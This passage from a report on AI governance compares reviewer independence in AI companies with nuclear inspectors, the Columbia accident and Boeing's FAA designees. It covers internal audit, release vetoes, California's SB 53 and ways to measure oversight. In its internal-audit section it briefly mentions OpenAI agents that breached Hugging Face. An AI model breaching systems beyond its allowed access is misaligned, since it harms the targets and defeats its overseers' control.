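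Microsoft does both. In 2026 it introduced learning paths for different roles, and since January it has held more than 45 sessions on responsible AI for data scientists and other technical staff, with over 4,000 attendees. Its workshops on security threats to AI agents drew more than 3,000 engineers. Its general conduct course, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, has a 99% completion rate. The web page for Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives a total of nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers trained. These numbers show that a large company can get people to attend training, but they don't measure what anyone did differently afterwards.

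The evidence that practitioners lack knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that training changes their work. In several surveys in the review, practitioners named lack of knowledge and training as their main obstacle, but a course that people want may still make no difference. Training and coaching had made little difference to the data scientists whom Nahar and her colleagues observed. Training probably helps most when someone wants to do the work but doesn't know how.

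A company can test its own training at little cost. If it has 20 technical teams, it could train ten of them, chosen at random, in January and the rest in May. Between those dates, it would compare how early teams in each group contacted governance staff about new projects and how many of their changes were put in the wrong risk tier. Participants could also search an old release for known faults before the course, then search a different release of similar difficulty three months later. With only ten teams in each group, the comparison would detect only a large effect. But if the trained teams find more faults in the exercise and still contact the reviewer only after signing the supplier's contract, the company should change its purchasing procedure before it pays for another course.

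## How to stay independent while working closely

Training, exchanges and joint planning bring governance staff closer to the people they review. There is a serious argument that this could make oversight worse:

1. Oversight fails mainly because reviewers lack power, not because they lack understanding.
2. Closer contact gives reviewers more understanding but no more power.
3. Closer contact also invites capture, a reviewer's gradual adoption of the aims of the people under review.
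4. Closer contact therefore leaves the main problem unsolved and may weaken oversight.

### Testing the argument

The interviews with AI ethics staff support the claim about power, but "mainly" overstates the evidence, since Deng and colleagues found missing expertise in about as many studies as low priority. The retailer had both problems. A director launched the refund assistant without the language test, and nobody in governance knew that an engineer could raise the refund limit by editing one line.

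Contact with engineers can give a reviewer influence, though no formal power. An objection is easy to accept before the company signs a contract, and engineers find it harder to dismiss someone who can name the setting that needs to change. But this influence depends on goodwill, which tends to run out when an objection would delay a launch.

A reviewer may be captured by relying on the team for information, hoping to join it one day, or starting to think of its launch as a shared success. Bribes are seldom involved. Capture matters because the people who build AI have different priorities from the public. In a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues describe, the US public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. The evidence that contact causes capture comes mostly from older industries, and it shows that the danger is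 real but not how large it is.

Keeping reviewers at a distance is risky too, because a reviewer who does not understand a system cannot find its faults and has to accept the team's account of it, much as a captured reviewer would. The argument against close contact also assumes that a company adds contact and changes nothing else. A company could let reviewers work beside engineers while someone other than those engineers sets the reviewers' pay and protects their right to object. Nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation have all tried versions of this.

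### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, an arrangement that began as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. They inspect the plant, respond to incidents and give senior NRC managers expert knowledge of the site. Such close contact could weaken their independence, but they work for a regulator that can order the plant to shut down.

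The NRC tries to limit capture in several ways. Inspectors usually live near the plant, so the agency discourages them from socializing with plant employees and makes them disclose any existing relationships, according to an NRC fact sheet (2022). They may stay at one plant for up to seven years. In a manual that appears to cover nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC (2026) also tells resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. A new inspector typically overlaps with the previous one for about three months.

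Rotation reduces expertise. In 1997 the NRC's commissioners wanted advice on how to balance objectivity against continuity. NRC staff (1997) reported that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that their turnover rate had risen in each of the previous four years. In another document on rotation, the NRC mentions the hardship of moving a family and asks whether a plant's record calls for keeping an inspector who knows the plant or sending someone with a fresh view.

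These rules strongly suggest that an experienced regulator takes capture seriously, but they are no evidence that seven years is the right limit. Testing that limit would require comparing what inspectors find in their first year and in their seventh.

### The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

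The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who checked it, and its budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One safety manager held four roles across different levels of NASA and had to assess his own work. Safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis without question or argue in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability".

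During the flight, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but "simply listened and concurred", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Contractors had estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. NASA's engineers and managers accepted the results, though they did not have the training to evaluate them. Some engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers asked them to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without the photographs.

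The case supports both sides. The safety staff lacked power, as the argument predicts, but a safety officer with more power might still have accepted the same estimate if they could not evaluate Crater.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, analyse hazards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and have the sole right to grant waivers, which are permissions to depart from a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The board wanted it staffed by people who could do the engineering themselves, and according to NASA's page about the accident, it was to have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

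One of its models was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Key headquarters staff there regularly rotate into the field to stay familiar with the work. The director serves for at least eight years, because the head of an organisation needs enough time and security to make unpopular decisions. The NRC's maximum term is meant to stop an inspector at one plant from growing too close to its staff.

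Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets before US Air Force launches and has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The board gives a failure probability of 2.9% for launches with these checks and 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and budgets may also have differed, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

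The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. These employees understand the aircraft and have legal authority, but Boeing pays them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed them on technical mistakes, Boeing's lack of openness and "regulatory capture" of the FAA. The committee's summary of the findings (2020) described multiple instances in which authorised Boeing employees failed to tell the FAA about potential safety or certification problems. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but experts later found that part of the conflict of interest remained.

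Those experts completed the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drawing on over 250 interviews. By then Boeing had more than 1,000 authorised employees and had changed who managed them. The panel found that the change reduced opportunities for retaliation, but Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

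FAA staff also told the panel that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing and overruled both the authorised employees and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. An employee with formal authority can therefore be overruled without knowing there was a dispute.

Protecting independence also made some employees hesitant to discuss compliance with colleagues on the other side, because a heated conversation could look like interference. A company that punishes pressure on reviewers also has to make clear that engineers may argue with them. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, but accepting them does not mean that Boeing or the FAA has carried them out.

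### What AI companies can copy

The conflicts over money and deadlines are almost the same in AI companies. A governance officer whose bonus comes from the product department has the same problem as a shuttle safety manager. Companies can also copy the arrangement in which a reviewer works near the engineers but answers to someone else. This matters most for governance officers who work in technical teams and for champions, who already report to the managers whose projects they may question.

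An NRC inspector's power comes from working for the government. An AI company's reviewer works for the company however it is organised, so only an outside body can be independent of the whole company.

Nuclear inspectors and aircraft certifiers also check against detailed requirements that engineers developed over decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes AI standards and evaluation methods as still in their early stages. An AI reviewer therefore has to decide both what counts as safe enough and whether a system meets that standard, which makes it easier for a team to change the reviewer's mind.

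The seven-year limit is probably too long for a company whose assistant changes every week. A reasonable starting point would be two years with one team, a month's overlap with the next reviewer and a week each year with another team. If only one employee understands a system well enough to review it, the company should train someone else before rotating that person.

### Reporting lines and internal audit

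Many companies separate responsibilities with the three-lines model. In an AI company, the technical team is the first line and manages the risks of its own system. Governance staff are the second line, which sets the rules, advises the team and checks its work. Internal audit is the third line. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit's job as assessing whether the company's risk management, controls and governance are effective, and reporting independently to the board of directors.

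Internal auditors can check a sample of past releases instead of approving every one. At the retailer, the team would run the refund tests and a governance officer would review them. Some months later, an auditor would choose 20 releases and check whether the officer saw the right version, whether the team kept its promises and whether anyone had pressed the officer to agree. The officer can work closely with the engineers because someone more distant checks the result.

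The three lines of defense model has critics. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which applies the model to AI companies, cites a work whose title questions whether the lines are "just lines in the sand". Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it and that it depends on individuals who can recognise bad practices. An auditor who knows only financial controls could confirm that the retailer held every required meeting without noticing that the team had tested the wrong model.

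To make capture harder, the board should approve the chief auditor's budget, pay and dismissal, and someone without launch targets should decide governance officers' pay and promotion. The Boeing panel's findings suggest asking reviewers who actually assigns their work and influences their pay, because the official organization chart may be out of date.

Internal audit could be especially useful for AI systems that a company uses or tests only internally, such as the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that outside checks mostly miss the risks from using and testing systems internally before release. A small company can't afford an audit department, but it could pay an outside specialist to trace a few releases once a year.

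### The power to stop a release

A company should name one person who can stop a release, and a deputy for when that person is away. If any committee member may object but nobody has the job of deciding, each can assume another will act. In 2002, before the Columbia accident, a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a shuttle launch. The accident board called the idea imperfect, but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to halt preparations.

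Someone with a veto may use it too often, since people will blame them for a harmful release but seldom for a useful product that came out late. The company can limit this by agreeing in advance on the grounds for stopping a release, setting a deadline for the decision and allowing an appeal to a named executive.

An executive who overrules the reviewer should write down the objection, the evidence on each side, the reason for going ahead, the safeguard that replaces the missing one and the date the permission ends. The executive should speak to the reviewer first. A copy should go to the board's risk committee, immediately in serious cases and otherwise every quarter.

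The expiry date needs a consequence, because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. The shuttle programme had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. The retailer's director allowed the launch on condition that the team ran the language test within 30 days. An engineer could have set the refund tool to switch off on day 31 unless the reviewer had recorded a result.

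Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's preparedness framework, a group of senior safety staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

This makes clear who is responsible, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company can stop a release. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and the Columbia board wanted to keep the power to grant waivers away from people with those concerns. The main protection is therefore the company's board, which can act only if it hears of a disagreement before the release.

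### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

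| Safeguard | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | The company must publish how its internal governance works but can choose the structure | An executive who monitors severe risks may not also run research or product development |
| Internal audit | No requirement | Someone must give the board or another independent body assurance, with support from internal audit or an equivalent |
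| Power to stop a release | No requirement to name anyone | The company may not proceed while it considers the risks unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself |
| Role of the board | Officers and directors must hear about employees' anonymous reports at least every quarter | A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management |
| Protected reporting | Protection for certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers | No retaliation against workers who report severe risks to the authorities |

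Neither the code nor SB 53 gives a reviewer a veto. The code sets more requirements for a company's structure, while SB 53 has more detailed rules on reports from staff. Under SB 53, large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An internal reporting channel is useful only if employees trust it. Many of the Boeing employees whom the FAA panel interviewed doubted that the company's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Some managers who handled pay and discipline might also have to investigate reports from their own departments. For cases like these, employees need a way to report outside the company without having to resign first, as David Robinson did before publishing his criticism of OpenAI.

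SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only their reports of catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. It may not cover a software engineer who volunteers as a champion, and it would not cover a report that a refund assistant treats some customers unfairly. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report other breaches of the law, though it may not protect those who report a release that is unwise but legal. Companies should therefore extend their own protection to every employee and contractor, and ensure that confidentiality agreements do not prevent anyone from speaking to the authorities.

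### When safeguards are only symbolic

A company can adopt all these safeguards and still make much the same decisions and run much the same risks. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance.

Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what a fair employer had to do. Companies created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these helped employees, but others did little. Judges increasingly accepted the existence of such measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so companies had in effect helped to define what it meant to obey the law.

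Ari Waldman applied this account to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Waldman argues that compliance staff, lawyers and software vendors turned broad privacy duties into assessments, training courses and records that protect the company in an investigation, while its products may still collect as much data as before.

AI governance is open to the same problem because its rules are often vague and the companies write many of the details themselves. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it. Close cooperation can make this worse. If a form satisfies the governance officer and takes the engineers only ten minutes, neither side has much reason to ask whether it protects customers.

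But procedures can be useful even though some are only symbolic. A complaints office with little power at first may attract capable staff and become more effective, and a written policy gives employees something to hold the company to. It is hard to tell whether a company's procedures are useful or only symbolic. When the FAA panel asked Boeing for measures of how well its efforts to protect the authorised employees' judgement were working, Boeing provided none, and the panel could not tell how much difference those efforts had made.

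### Tests of whether oversight has improved

Suppose the retailer places a governance officer in the refund team. A year later, the average wait for a review has fallen from 21 days to 5, the engineers rate the officer highly, and formal objections have dropped from 12 to 3. The officer may be preventing problems earlier or may have stopped objecting to them. Four tests can help show which is happening, but no single test is enough.

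**Decisions changed by review.** The company counts the reviews that changed the system, its tests or its release date, and leaves out those that changed only documents. It should count early advice separately. Otherwise, an officer who persuades the team to drop a risky supplier in March will seem to have achieved nothing by the launch in May. A low count can also mean that a good team left reviewers little to correct. Reviewers can raise the count by demanding trivial changes, and engineers can raise it by leaving obvious faults for reviewers to find. Someone from another department should therefore read a sample of the reviews and judge whether each change reduced a real risk.

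To test reviewers, someone outside both groups plants faults in the files from past releases, such as a test result from the wrong checkpoint or a refund limit above the approved one. The faults must never go into a live product. Reviewers know that these tests happen but not which files contain the faults.

If the reviewers find seven of ten planted faults, the 95% Wilson interval for their detection rate runs from 40% to 89%, so a test this small can show only whether their detection is badly wrong or roughly right. If they also find 14 real faults in the same files, a rough estimate of the total is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, which would mean they missed about six. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier because the person planting them has to think of them first. A manager can also ruin the test by warning the reviewers, and reviewers may learn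 to recognise the kinds of fault one person plants.

The same exercise can distinguish better understanding from capture. The company gives identical files to officers who work with the team and to equally experienced reviewers who do not, then records which faults each person finds and which they would let through. If the officers find more faults than the reviewers, working with the team has probably improved their understanding. If the officers find the faults but let more of them through, the company should suspect capture, but it should first ask for their reasons, since they may know of a safeguard that the file leaves out.

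One measure of review is the number of incidents it should have caught. After each incident, an investigator works out whether the change went through review and whether the evidence available at the time should have raised concern. The investigator should see the original file before learning what went wrong, because almost any warning looks obvious afterwards. A low count may mean that nobody is looking for incidents. Even with perfect detection, 60 releases without an incident are compatible with a true rate of almost 5% per release. Companies can also lower the count by defining "incident" narrowly, so it should include near misses and customer complaints. Managers shouldn't punish a team whose count rises because it started reporting honestly.

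The company records each objection that a reviewer takes to a higher level, how long the answer took, who decided, the written reasons and whether anyone carried out the conditions. If a high share of these objections succeed, reviewers may be escalating only the ones they expect to win. A year without any escalated objections may mean that everyone agreed or that people were afraid. The auditor should therefore interview reviewers in private about objections they decided not to raise. The auditor should also check what happened to the pay, assignments and promotions of people who objected a year or two earlier. Three or four cases are too few to prove retaliation or rule it out, but if all of those people have moved to less important work, the board should find out why.
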